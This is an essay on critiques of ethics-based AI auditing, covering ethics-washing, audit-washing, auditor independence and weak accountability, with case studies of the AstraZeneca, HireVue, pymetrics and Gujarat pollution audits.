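# Critiques of ethics-based AI auditing: ethics-washing, auditor independence and weak accountability

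## What ethics-based auditing is and what its advocates claim

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's conduct, or the AI systems it builds and uses, conform to ethical principles or norms. By the end of the 2010s, governments, companies and NGOs had published many sets of principles for AI, most of which converge on five: beneficence, non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Following them was voluntary, and developers who wanted to honour a principle such as justice had little guidance on how to tell whether a system met it. Advocates of EBA propose to fill this gap by borrowing the routines that accountants and safety inspectors already used to check practice against a standard.

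The best-known advocates of ethics-based auditing (EBA), Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi of the Oxford Internet Institute, describe it in their commentary *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021) as a mechanism organisations can use to control or influence the behaviour of their AI systems. An auditor may examine the reasoning behind a system's decisions, its source code or the effects of its outputs, or may examine only the people and procedures around it. In his doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Mökander reserves the term for audits against principles that an organisation has adopted voluntarily, as distinct from audits of legal compliance or technical robustness. He grants that one procedure can serve several of these purposes. EBA therefore tests whether an organisation follows its own principles, so a company with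 undemanding principles could pass easily. Mökander puts the comparison of different sets of principles outside the scope of his thesis.

Mökander and Floridi place EBA "over and above" existing law. They explain their reasons most fully a year later in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), a case study of the drug company AstraZeneca. They point out that the EU's AI Act, then a draft, would require conformity assessments only of "high-risk" systems, and that most systems are not high-risk. They add that a use of AI can deserve scrutiny even when it is legal. The philosophers Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, also address ethics beyond what the law requires, which they call "soft ethics", following Floridi.

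*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 chatbot models against norms of this kind, the behavioural guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which include traits such as "rational optimism". For each guideline, one language model wrote test prompts, the model under audit answered them, and a further model judged whether the answers complied. When each developer's own model was the judge, Anthropic's models followed their developer's guidelines about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but one result is relevant to EBA in general, because an auditor who applies a principle also applies any flaws in its wording. OpenAI's guideline on imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR is what would have prevented the harm.

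In a related criticism, Ratti and Graves argue that broad principles are difficult to translate into anything AI practitioners can use from day to day. They want to keep EBA but change its baseline, so that an auditor of a medical tool would ask whether it widens or narrows what people are really able to do and be.

### Who does the auditing

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is one kind of AI auditing. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) define an AI audit as evaluating an AI system against specific criteria and reporting the findings to the auditee (the organisation under audit), the public or another body such as a regulator. They sort auditors by their relation to the auditee.

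First-party auditors are the auditee's own staff. Amazon's internal reviewers, for example, found that an experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and news broke in 2018 that the company had abandoned it. Second-party auditors are contractors, as the consultancy ORCAA was when it audited the candidate-screening firm HireVue. Third-party auditors have no contract with the auditee. ProPublica's journalists, for example, analysed Northpointe's scores for predicting reoffending and showed that they falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

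Mökander and Floridi would accept a government body, an outside contractor or a designated unit inside the audited organization as the auditor, provided the audit runs independently of the organization's day-to-day management. This condition is much weaker than requiring that the auditor have no contract with the organization, and an employee could satisfy it.

### What the advocates ask for and promise

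Mökander and Floridi set a "gold standard" of five properties for EBA. It should be continuous, meaning that auditors keep monitoring what a system does and documenting how it performs. It should be holistic, because an AI system works among people and institutions, so auditors have to judge it against the available alternatives, including the human decision-maker it might replace. It should be dialectic, meaning that auditors make sure the right questions have come up, since ethics doesn't provide ready-made answers. It should be strategic, fitting the organisation's policies and the incentives of its staff so that doing the right thing is easy. It should also be design-driven, with audit results feeding into the next version of the system, where developers should build in interpretability and robustness from the start.

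Several of these properties call for the auditor to work closely with developers. An auditor who talks with them regularly and helps shape the next design learns things an outsider would miss, but also acquires a stake in the product.

The commentary lists six benefits of EBA. It can support managers' decisions by making a system's outcomes visible, and it can tell individuals why a decision went against them and how to contest it. It allows each sector its own approach. It can relieve suffering, because auditors may anticipate a harm before it occurs. It can allocate accountability through existing governance structures, and it can balance conflicting interests, for instance by letting only an authorised third party see sensitive information. A later review, *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), adds benefits for the audited organisation, including regulatory preparedness, recruitment and reputation.

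Advocates argued all of this from first principles. The 2021 commentary contains no data, and in the AstraZeneca study Mökander and Floridi themselves wrote that research had not yet shown that different EBA procedures are feasible and effective.

### What they concede

The same short commentary names 16 constraints on EBA.

| Type | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | People disagree about high-level principles; values conflict and force trade-offs; the side effects of complex systems are hard to quantify; simplified explanations lose information |
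| Technical | AI systems can be opaque; audits put data integrity and privacy at risk; step-by-step compliance checks do not suit agile software development; behaviour in tests may not predict behaviour in use |
| Economic and social | Audits may burden some sectors or groups more than others; ethical alignment has to be weighed against incentives to innovate; audits are vulnerable to adversarial behaviour; the changes that AI brings about make it hard to settle what should trigger an audit; audits may reflect and reinforce existing power |
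| Organisational and institutional | It is unclear who audits whom; auditors may lack access or information; AI systems cross national jurisdictions |

Mökander and Floridi acknowledge some of the problems that later became central to critiques of ethics-based auditing (EBA). They write that EBA is only as good as the institutions behind it, and that a clear institutional structure is lacking. They also accept that when an audit reveals a flaw, "asymmetries of power" may prevent anyone from correcting it.

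Advocates say that EBA should complement regulation, certification and human oversight, not replace law, and that societies must resist a shift of power from the courts to private actors. They also worry that overly strict laws would stifle innovation. They propose that governments keep the supreme power to sanction and to authorise independent agencies, which would carry out the audits. The advocates therefore already agree with critics who say that voluntary audits cannot replace regulation.

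However, Mökander and Floridi do not say what a government would be punishing when an auditee fails. This is not obvious if EBA concerns conduct beyond what the law requires and the auditee chose the principles. The government might be punishing the auditee for misleading the public about its own principles.

Mökander concedes more in his later work. He writes in his thesis that without a shared understanding of what EBA is, claims that a system has been audited are hard to verify and may even do harm by creating a false sense of security. In his review of the field, he reports two objections, that audits commissioned by technology providers lack independence and that nobody can easily check a provider's claim to have had an audit. He comments that these objections "should be taken seriously".

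### The AstraZeneca audit

So far this section has described what advocates of EBA propose. The most detailed published account of EBA inside a large company is of AstraZeneca, which employs more than 76,000 people. In November 2020 its board published ethical principles under which the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". The company had its practice audited against these principles in the last quarter of 2021.

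AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the work, and a large professional services firm, unnamed because of a non-disclosure agreement, carried it out. Mökander and Floridi call the firm an independent third party, but since AstraZeneca hired it, it was a second-party auditor in the terms used here. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and then looked in depth at selected projects that developed or used AI. They interviewed decision-makers and read sample documentation, but did not review source code, data sets or model outputs. One puzzled participant said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Even this relatively light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours.

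The researchers followed AstraZeneca for 12 months. They joined weekly online meetings, both internal ones and those with the auditors. They also read working documents and interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each, some more than once. They took notes but did not record the interviews.

Most of the difficulties they found were familiar ones of corporate governance. AstraZeneca's business areas operate independently and understood risk differently: research staff tended to think of patients, commercial staff of money and contracts. People also disagreed about which systems counted as AI. The company settled this with examples. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test in data analysis. This was workable, but it left AstraZeneca without a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended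 on the business to pick the projects they would examine in depth. That is probably the most important detail in the study for judging whether the auditors saw the worst cases.

Systems bought from outside also caused problems, because neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained them. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company that audits only the systems it builds may outsource its riskier projects. A year after the principles came out, staff in parts of the organisation still did not know about the document that turned those principles into working rules.

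The study also found some benefits of EBA. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up their own governance. The researchers thought the most useful moments came when auditors and in-house experts argued over how to measure a property such as fairness. These arguments fit the "dialectic" ideal well.

Mökander and Floridi's study is good evidence that a large company can carry out EBA, but it provides almost no evidence that EBA makes the company's AI more ethical. They set out to describe the challenges of implementing EBA and did not measure its effect on the behaviour of AI systems. They report no faults in any particular system, and no changes to one. They write that an audit of processes can verify claims about a provider's quality management, but that an audit with no technical element is "fundamentally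 unable" to verify how self-learning systems affect the world over time.

The authors also declare a competing interest. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research through a studentship, which the University of Oxford administered and paid out, and the company approved the study. The authors say that there were no direct payments between AstraZeneca and Mökander and that the research was academically independent. They acknowledge that such ties can put pressure on researchers to produce "positive" results, and say they set clear boundaries to manage it. At least two of the people they thank for comments on earlier versions, Margi Sheth and Peder Blomgren, appear in Mökander's thesis as AstraZeneca staff. None of this discredits the findings, several of which are unflattering to the company, but the fullest account of EBA in practice does come from its leading advocates, with money and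 access from the audited company.

### The critics' wider target

Few of the main critics write about EBA by name. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed people across the whole field of algorithmic auditing. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic papers and the work of journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. The standards in those audits ranged from loosely worded AI principles to exact numerical thresholds for hiring tools. EBA is one part of that field, so how far a general criticism applies to it has to be judged case by case.

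Three objections matter most. A company can cite an audit as a reason for governments not to regulate it. This is a form of ethics-washing, a show of commitment to ethics without the conduct to match. Auditors have reasons to be lenient when the company they audit chooses them, pays them and supplies their information. And when an audit finds a fault, often nobody acts, because nobody has both the power and the duty to do so.

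## Ethics-washing: when an audit stands in for regulation

The idea that a company could hold off regulation by pointing to an audit comes from a broader criticism of ethics in technology policy. Wagner (2018) made that criticism in a short essay, *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, three years before Mökander and Floridi's commentary on ethics-based auditing. He wrote about ethical frameworks (published sets of principles), not audits. His argument has three premises.

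Wagner's first objection is that ethical commitments are not binding. In 2018 the European Commission announced that it would draft AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter was already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply call for it to be applied to digital technology. He argues that treating the Charter's rights as ethical guidance reduced them to "potential" rights, which nobody could claim in court and whose violation the Commission would probably act on only once it was frequent and widely known.

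He also argues that companies and governments offer ethics when people are asking for law. He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was then at the centre of a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for it.

The remaining premise is that pressure for legislation then falls, which Wagner implies more than he shows. He observes that talk of ethical technology has grown alongside resistance to any regulation, but this does not show that one caused the other. His own example also turned out differently from what he feared. The EU has since passed a binding AI Act, so the guidelines did not replace the law, though they may have delayed it.

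In a note, Wagner credits the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner adds "ethics-shopping", a danger that the Commission's own ethics advisers had raised. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, Floridi (2019) later defined ethics-shopping as picking or mixing principles from the many on offer to justify what an organisation already does, instead of changing what it does to meet a public standard. He counted more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics from the previous two years alone.

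Wagner does not want to abandon ethics. He asks that a serious, or "thick", ethical approach meet at least six conditions:

1. It involves all relevant stakeholders early and regularly.
2. It provides for external, independent oversight, which need not be public.
3. It makes decisions transparent, including the reasons for them.
4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can plausibly justify choosing those values over others.
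5. It does not substitute ethics for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. It states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

EBA could help an organisation meet some of these conditions. An outside auditor could provide the oversight, and a published audit could show why managers made their decisions. But an auditor who checks an organisation against its own principles cannot tell whether it adopted them for convenience.

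### Replies from the defenders of ethics

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that people have used the word "ethics" to push for deregulation and self-regulation, but she thinks some critics have overreacted. They treat moral philosophy as the same thing as ethics boards, self-governance schemes and public relations, and dismiss all of it together, which she calls "ethics bashing". Bietti sees philosophy as a way of examining any policy, including self-regulation.

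This is a fair correction, though it does not help the advocates of EBA much. Bietti defends ethics as a form of inquiry and says moral philosophy does not prescribe any particular governance structure. An audit is such a structure. Her defence probably best fits the debates within EBA over how to measure fairness, which Mökander and Floridi valued most at AstraZeneca.

Floridi had conceded much of the criticism before he and Mökander wrote about ethics-based auditing. His 2019 list of five malpractices starts with ethics-shopping. "Ethics bluewashing" is making misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to look more ethical than one is. "Ethics lobbying" is using ethics to delay, weaken, replace or avoid good and necessary legislation. "Ethics dumping" is doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home and importing the results, and "ethics shirking" is doing less ethical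 work in places where it seems to bring a lower return.

Ethics lobbying is very close to what Wagner described. Floridi thinks it may fail in the long run because legislation tends to catch up, but he expects the delay to do damage. He adds that even the suspicion of ethics lobbying discredits honest self-regulation. In his view, self-regulation cannot replace law but can complement it where no law exists yet, where a law needs ethical interpretation, or where the law permits something better left undone or fails to require something worth doing.

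Wagner's worry remains even though Mökander and Floridi later gave ethics-based auditing the same complementary role. He is concerned with what companies and governments do with an ethical framework once they have it, whatever its authors intended. He grants that many proponents of ethical approaches think long and hard about their work.

### What counts as ethics-washing

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, reviewed 15 publications that define ethics-washing and found a common pattern in which an organisation signals a commitment to ethics that its intentions or behaviour do not sufficiently match. They choose behaviour as the criterion because outsiders cannot observe intentions. They leave open how large the mismatch has to be, but suggest considering both its size and the harm it could cause. For example, overstating how carefully a system was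 tested for bias is serious if the system can lead to a false arrest.

Their main example is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. The members were unpaid, would have met four times a year, and could only make recommendations that Google's developers were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days of criticism over its membership. Floridi was a member, as he disclosed in his article on the five malpractices.

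Biddle and colleagues judge an organisation against the values it signals, whether or not those values are good. By this standard, a company that passes its audit because its principles are undemanding is not guilty of ethics-washing and can be accused only of ethics-shopping.

Suppose an auditor honestly examines one product and says so, but the client then advertises that its products are fair. The auditor has done nothing wrong. The client has claimed more than the audit supports, but under the behavioural definition it is ethics-washing only if its conduct falls short of its claims. That would be so if the unexamined products were unfair, or if the client also claimed to be transparent, since overselling an audit is not transparent. Biddle and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an ethics office has real power and does good work but is too small for its organisation. The organisation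 may still be ethics-washing because it advertises values that so small an office cannot secure.

If a company commissions a worthless audit and never mentions it to anyone, the audit has failed, but the company is not ethics-washing because it has signalled nothing. It has wasted its money, and its managers may feel safer than they should.

### From ethics-washing to audit-washing

Goodman and Trehu (2022) extended the charge of ethics-washing to audits in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*. They develop it most fully in the version that the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, published as *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. Audit-washing occurs when an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a company complies with norms or laws, so the company gets credit for compliance without doing the work it requires. Audit-washing adds an outside auditor's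 endorsement to the company's own claims, and people who would discount a company's praise of itself may believe an outsider.

Goodman and Trehu give the example of the outside assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often requires when it settles a case with a company over privacy violations. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although in the same period courts had ruled against it in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Goodman and Trehu explain that an assessment is less rigorous than an audit because the assessor measures a firm against the firm's own goals rather than a third party's standards. By that distinction, much ethics-based auditing would count as assessment, so their warning applies especially to it. Making a review compulsory evidently does not fix a weak standard, since a regulator had ordered these assessments.

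Goodman and Trehu also discuss the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. Two years later the auditors published an 89-page report describing some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". The audit is hard to call ethics-washing in the behavioural sense, since anyone could read how the company had fallen short. Goodman and Trehu still see a risk of audit-washing in it, because no standard defined a pass.

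### HireVue's audit

Critics most often cite the case of HireVue, whose software interviews and scores job applicants. More than 700 companies were using it in early 2021, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. HireVue had drawn heavy criticism for analysing applicants' faces, and a privacy group had complained about it to the FTC. ORCAA, a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, audited one of HireVue's products in April and May 2020.

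HireVue and ORCAA both helped set the audit's scope. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company was open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to look at a single use case. ORCAA writes in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that it encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" use case. The audit covered ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, which produced scores in eight areas such as adaptability and teamwork. Employers used the scores to rank applicants. The top group went on to an in-person interview, the bottom group received a rejection, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. The audit left out the custom assessments that HireVue designs around a particular client's goals, such as sales.

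ORCAA interviewed HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It mapped their concerns onto a grid, and the two companies decided which were most pressing. ORCAA also reviewed HireVue's documentation, but The Markup reports that it did not look at the code or the training data. Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted ORCAA's access.

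The clearest standard in the audit was a legal one, the US "four-fifths rule". A group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93, well above the 0.8 threshold. HireVue had been running this test before the audit. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that ORCAA judged compliance from HireVue's documents, without analysing the data for itself. Northeastern University researchers who audited Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, worked with source code and data and examined seven models.

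The audit did lead to some changes. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of video answers for a human to score because they had too little content. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often it set videos aside. ORCAA accepted the company's word about this and the other fixes without checking them independently.

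ORCAA's audit was ethics-based in the broad sense, since it started from people's ethical concerns about the product. It did not test HireVue against the company's own published AI principles, which the audit report mentions only in passing.

ORCAA concluded that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", referring to HireVue's ready-made assessments. When HireVue (2021) quoted this in a press release, it inserted its own name in square brackets before "assessments", so the finding appeared to cover its assessments in general. The release also called the use case "representative", although ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall" and that the audit was not comprehensive. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), a post on the company's blog, referred more narrowly to "a representative pre-built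 assessment", which is easier to defend.

HireVue replied to its critics that the press release had specified the scenario, which is true, and that the report was public. But VentureBeat found that readers had to sign a legal agreement, which Brookings describes as a nondisclosure agreement, before they could see the eight-page report. So when the news was fresh, people could read the caveats only if they signed, although the favourable sentence was open to everyone. By April 2022, the full document could be downloaded from HireVue's website, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

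HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had mischaracterised the audit. His denial is hard to accept after comparing the press release with the report, and the case is good evidence of audit-washing. Whether it was also ethics-washing depends on which commitment is being judged. HireVue presented itself as a leader in transparency, but its handling of the report did not match that. The audit could not establish whether the software treated applicants unfairly for most of the company's products.

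HireVue, however, is a poor example of an audit standing in for regulation, because nobody involved seems to have offered the audit as a reason not to legislate. In the blog post that announced the audit, Zuloaga said that the company had supported an Illinois law on AI in video interviews. Parker told VentureBeat that he would welcome a common standard for audits, whether from regulators or from industry, and ORCAA's chief strategist wanted the law to make companies disclose audit reports. These statements do not prove much, since a company may welcome rules that it expects to be mild. Two years later, HireVue (2023) engaged a different auditor to meet the rules that New York City was proposing.

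### What auditors say about their own work

HireVue's audit became known because the company publicised it, so it may not be typical. The best evidence on ordinary practice is *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, a 2024 interview study by Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez. It includes audits against a firm's own AI principles as well as against industry standards and guidelines, so much of what it describes is ethics-based auditing.

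The researchers invited 100 people they found through LinkedIn, company websites and their own contacts, and interviewed 34 of them between April and August 2022. The interviewees came from 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen organisations audited other companies, and in the other five the interviewees audited their own employer. Each interview lasted about 45 minutes. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts using a scheme of 96 codes.

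Most interviewees named regulation as a reason companies seek audits, and they mentioned the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, far more than any other law. The second most common reason was concern about reputation, often after a public outcry. But motives were mixed. One auditor in Singapore said clients who first seek an audit out of fear soon realise they do not want to use a bad model anyway.

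The findings of Schiff and colleagues bear on several of Wagner's six conditions, though the study was not designed to test them. Participation was weak, with auditors dealing mainly with data scientists, executives and risk managers, and only a few seeking out members of the public. External auditors were common, but most of their work did not meet the usual criteria for independence, and many interviewees doubted that their work was "true" auditing. Transparency was also poor. Many companies kept such bad records of their data and models that auditors could not trace how decisions had been made, and the auditors wrote their reports almost entirely for the client's own use.

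Auditors had no stable list of standards. They built their own frameworks, negotiated the scope of the audit with each client, and concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, giving less attention to principles that are harder to measure. Schiff and colleagues did see some convergence around the AI Act and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. The interviews contain little about the place of human rights or conflicts between ethics and law, except that auditors often had to decide for their clients what a vague rule required.

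Much of this work cannot be ethics-washing, however weak it is, because companies that keep an audit entirely to themselves are not signalling anything. The danger arises when a company announces that it has had an audit but withholds the findings, because outsiders then cannot check the claim against the evidence.

Schiff and colleagues interviewed only auditors, most of whom sell the service, and did not examine the audits themselves. Few people in that position would describe their work as a cover for bad conduct, so the interviews cannot show how common ethics-washing is. The researchers see the weaknesses they found as signs of a young field in transition and think it is too early to say it has failed. That was a reasonable view of the field in 2022, but it depends on later auditors doing better.

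### Whether audits delay regulation

None of these authors measured whether voluntary audits delay regulation. Wagner gives examples, Floridi argues without data and writes that companies "are at least suspected" of ethics lobbying, and Goodman and Trehu focus on whether audits are any good. A 2019 US bill that would have required companies to audit their algorithms and fix the biases they found never came to a vote, The Markup reports, but nobody in its article blames voluntary audits for that.

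The interviews suggest that companies often buy audits because they expect a law. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that clients set aside no real budget for AI ethics because there was no well-defined regulation. This fits the claim that EBA and law are complements, at least with respect to demand for audits. But audits could still delay regulation, since a company that expects a law may buy an audit either to prepare for it or to persuade legislators that it is unnecessary. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would need to know what companies told legislators about their audits, and whether laws came later or were weaker where companies had used that argument.

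## Auditor independence: who chooses, pays and limits the auditor

Most of the external auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed did not meet the usual criteria for independence. But writers on AI audits disagree about what those criteria should be, and an auditor who is independent by one common standard can be an insider by another.

### Three standards of independence

EU law takes a position between the test of Mökander and Floridi, which is separation from day-to-day management, and the rule that Costanza-Chock and colleagues apply in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, that a third-party auditor has no contract with the auditee. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, makes very large platforms and search engines undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. Under the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent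 and safe online environment*, the auditor:

- must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards;
- must not have audited the platform under this article for more than ten consecutive years;
- must not take a fee that depends on the result.

The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and the auditor's report must include a declaration of interests.

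None of these rules stops a platform from choosing its own auditor. The European Commission's detailed rules, as Eurlexa reproduces them, define the auditor as an organisation that the platform "has contracted". Birhane and colleagues count anyone under contract to the audited company as internal, whether the audit is voluntary or legally required. They therefore class Article 37 auditors as internal, although these auditors are described as independent in the law. They also require separation from the engineering team before they call an assessment an audit at all, so their minimum for an audit is close to Mökander and Floridi's test of independence.

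| Auditor | Separate from daily management | Article 37's rules on conflicts | No contract with the auditee |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house audit unit | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Hired firm that also advises the auditee on the same matters | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Hired firm with no such business | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Journalist who picks the target | Passes | Passes, but cannot do the official audit without a contract | Passes |

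The firm that audited AstraZeneca passes the weakest of these tests but fails the strictest. A non-disclosure agreement hides the firm's name, so outsiders can't check what else it sells to AstraZeneca or whether it would pass Article 37's test. This problem probably extends well beyond AstraZeneca. Mökander and Floridi noted in 2021 that PwC and Deloitte were developing frameworks to help clients design and deploy trustworthy AI, and their later case study lists both among the firms offering audits. The same firm could therefore advise on a system and then audit it.

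Article 37 audits mostly concern legal duties, so they are not ethics-based auditing. They also cover any commitments a platform has made under codes of conduct, and that part comes close to ethics-based auditing.

### Why a paying client might get a softer audit

Critics argue that hired auditors have an incentive to be lenient because the auditee selects and pays them. The auditor wants to be hired again, by this client or by others who hear how the audit went, so it has reason to accept a narrow scope, give the client the benefit of the doubt and word its findings gently. Outsiders cannot detect this leniency because they see only the report, and often not even that. The argument depends on this last point, because if readers could tell a lenient audit from a strict one, a reputation for leniency would make an auditor's approval worthless.

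Cathy O'Neil, whose consultancy audited HireVue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she could not insist on disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

The argument applies even to honest auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on audits in other industries and found several ways ordinary business ties affect judgement. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones. Financial auditors do worse work for clients who seem willing to buy other services from them later. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before.

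That last result raises a particular concern for EBA, because its advocates want continuous auditing, which involves a long relationship with the auditee. But Raji and colleagues report mixed evidence on forcing companies to change auditors, partly because an auditor needs time to learn how a firm works.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of the third step comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting industrial plants must submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, and until 2015 they hired and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The other plants kept the old system. For two years, the new system worked as follows:

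1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, often less than an honest audit would cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
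4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant. Back-checks at the same plants found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of particulate readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

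The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when the plant was not their paying client. This is strong evidence that the terms of the work mattered, not just the auditors' character.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, though the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and software picks the auditor.

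Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator already certified auditors, re-examined them every two years and could decertify them for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, whereas Article 37 allows ten. Auditors still misreported on a large scale. Mökander and Floridi's proposal that governments authorise independent agencies to carry out EBA would therefore not be enough if companies could choose among those agencies.

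Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one made the audits more accurate. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year trial of environmental audits, evidently this one, as showing that auditors are more accurate when the audited firm does not pay them, but random assignment and back-checks may also have contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the researchers had not randomised its timing.

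### What does not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and EBA findings are harder to check than pollution readings. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the results, but there is no such measurement for whether a company's AI is "human-centric". If a second auditor disagreed, the first might be biased or the two might simply read the principle differently, so it would be hard to base a bonus on accuracy. Even with a written code, food safety inspectors in a study cited by Raji and colleagues disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply it to the same conditions.

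Back-checks would work better for the parts of an AI audit that produce numbers, such as the pass rates of men and women in a hiring test. They could also catch an auditor who never read the documents or held the interviews that the report describes. In Gujarat, the low price of audits suggested that some auditors were not taking all their readings.

Gujarat's regulator could assign auditors to plants because audits were mandatory. A company that volunteers for an ethics-based audit can refuse an auditor it dislikes or drop the audit. Random assignment therefore needs a law, or at least an industry body that members would find hard to leave. Scale is another obstacle. A pollution auditor spent about three days a year at each plant, while AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 person-hours, and fewer people can do ethics-based audits.

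An AI auditor who depends on the client for future work has the same incentive to be lenient as a Gujarati auditor had before the reform, and the vaguer standards in AI auditing make leniency harder to detect. The experiment therefore makes the third step plausible for EBA, but its 29% and 80% figures can't be assumed to hold for AI.

### The pymetrics audit

Northeastern University researchers led by Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove audited pymetrics as contractors. They tested how the company's hiring software performed on deliberately biased data and presented their methods and results at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing. Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that many members of the FAccT community objected in an open letter. Pymetrics was marketing the work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", although it had funded the study and several of its employees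 were co-authors.

The disagreement was partly about what "third party" means. Raji and colleagues note that some people use the term for any hired outsider, as Mökander and Floridi did at AstraZeneca. Raji and colleagues themselves object to the terms of the pymetrics audit. The auditors called it a "cooperative audit", pymetrics helped frame the questions they would ask, and the contract restricted how widely they could share their findings.

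This is good evidence that a client can influence an audit's scope, but it is not evidence of false findings, and neither group of critics identifies a wrong result. The audit was also more open than most. The researchers published their methods and disclosed who had paid, so outsiders could see the conflict of interest and argue about it. If pymetrics had steered the auditors away from a question, however, outsiders could not have seen or debated that.

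### A survey of the auditors

Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI audits or related work, interviewed 10 leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and the others were mostly researchers and advocates. Of the 152 respondents, 90 were in the United States.

Of 43 auditors whom the researchers asked for a link to their audit process, seven provided any documentation and four provided results. Several said client confidentiality prevented disclosure. Yet 82% of respondents thought the law should require some disclosure, split almost evenly between those who wanted full results and those who wanted only key figures. When respondents named the best auditors, everyone they mentioned more than once had published at least one audit. These included Raji and Buolamwini, who co-wrote the paper,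 so the result may partly reflect whom the researchers knew and invited.

Auditors also had little power to make auditees act on their findings. Of the 43 who answered, 65% had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 53% could not require changes before a system went into use. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the auditee did not make, though auditees may have had good reasons to reject some of this advice.

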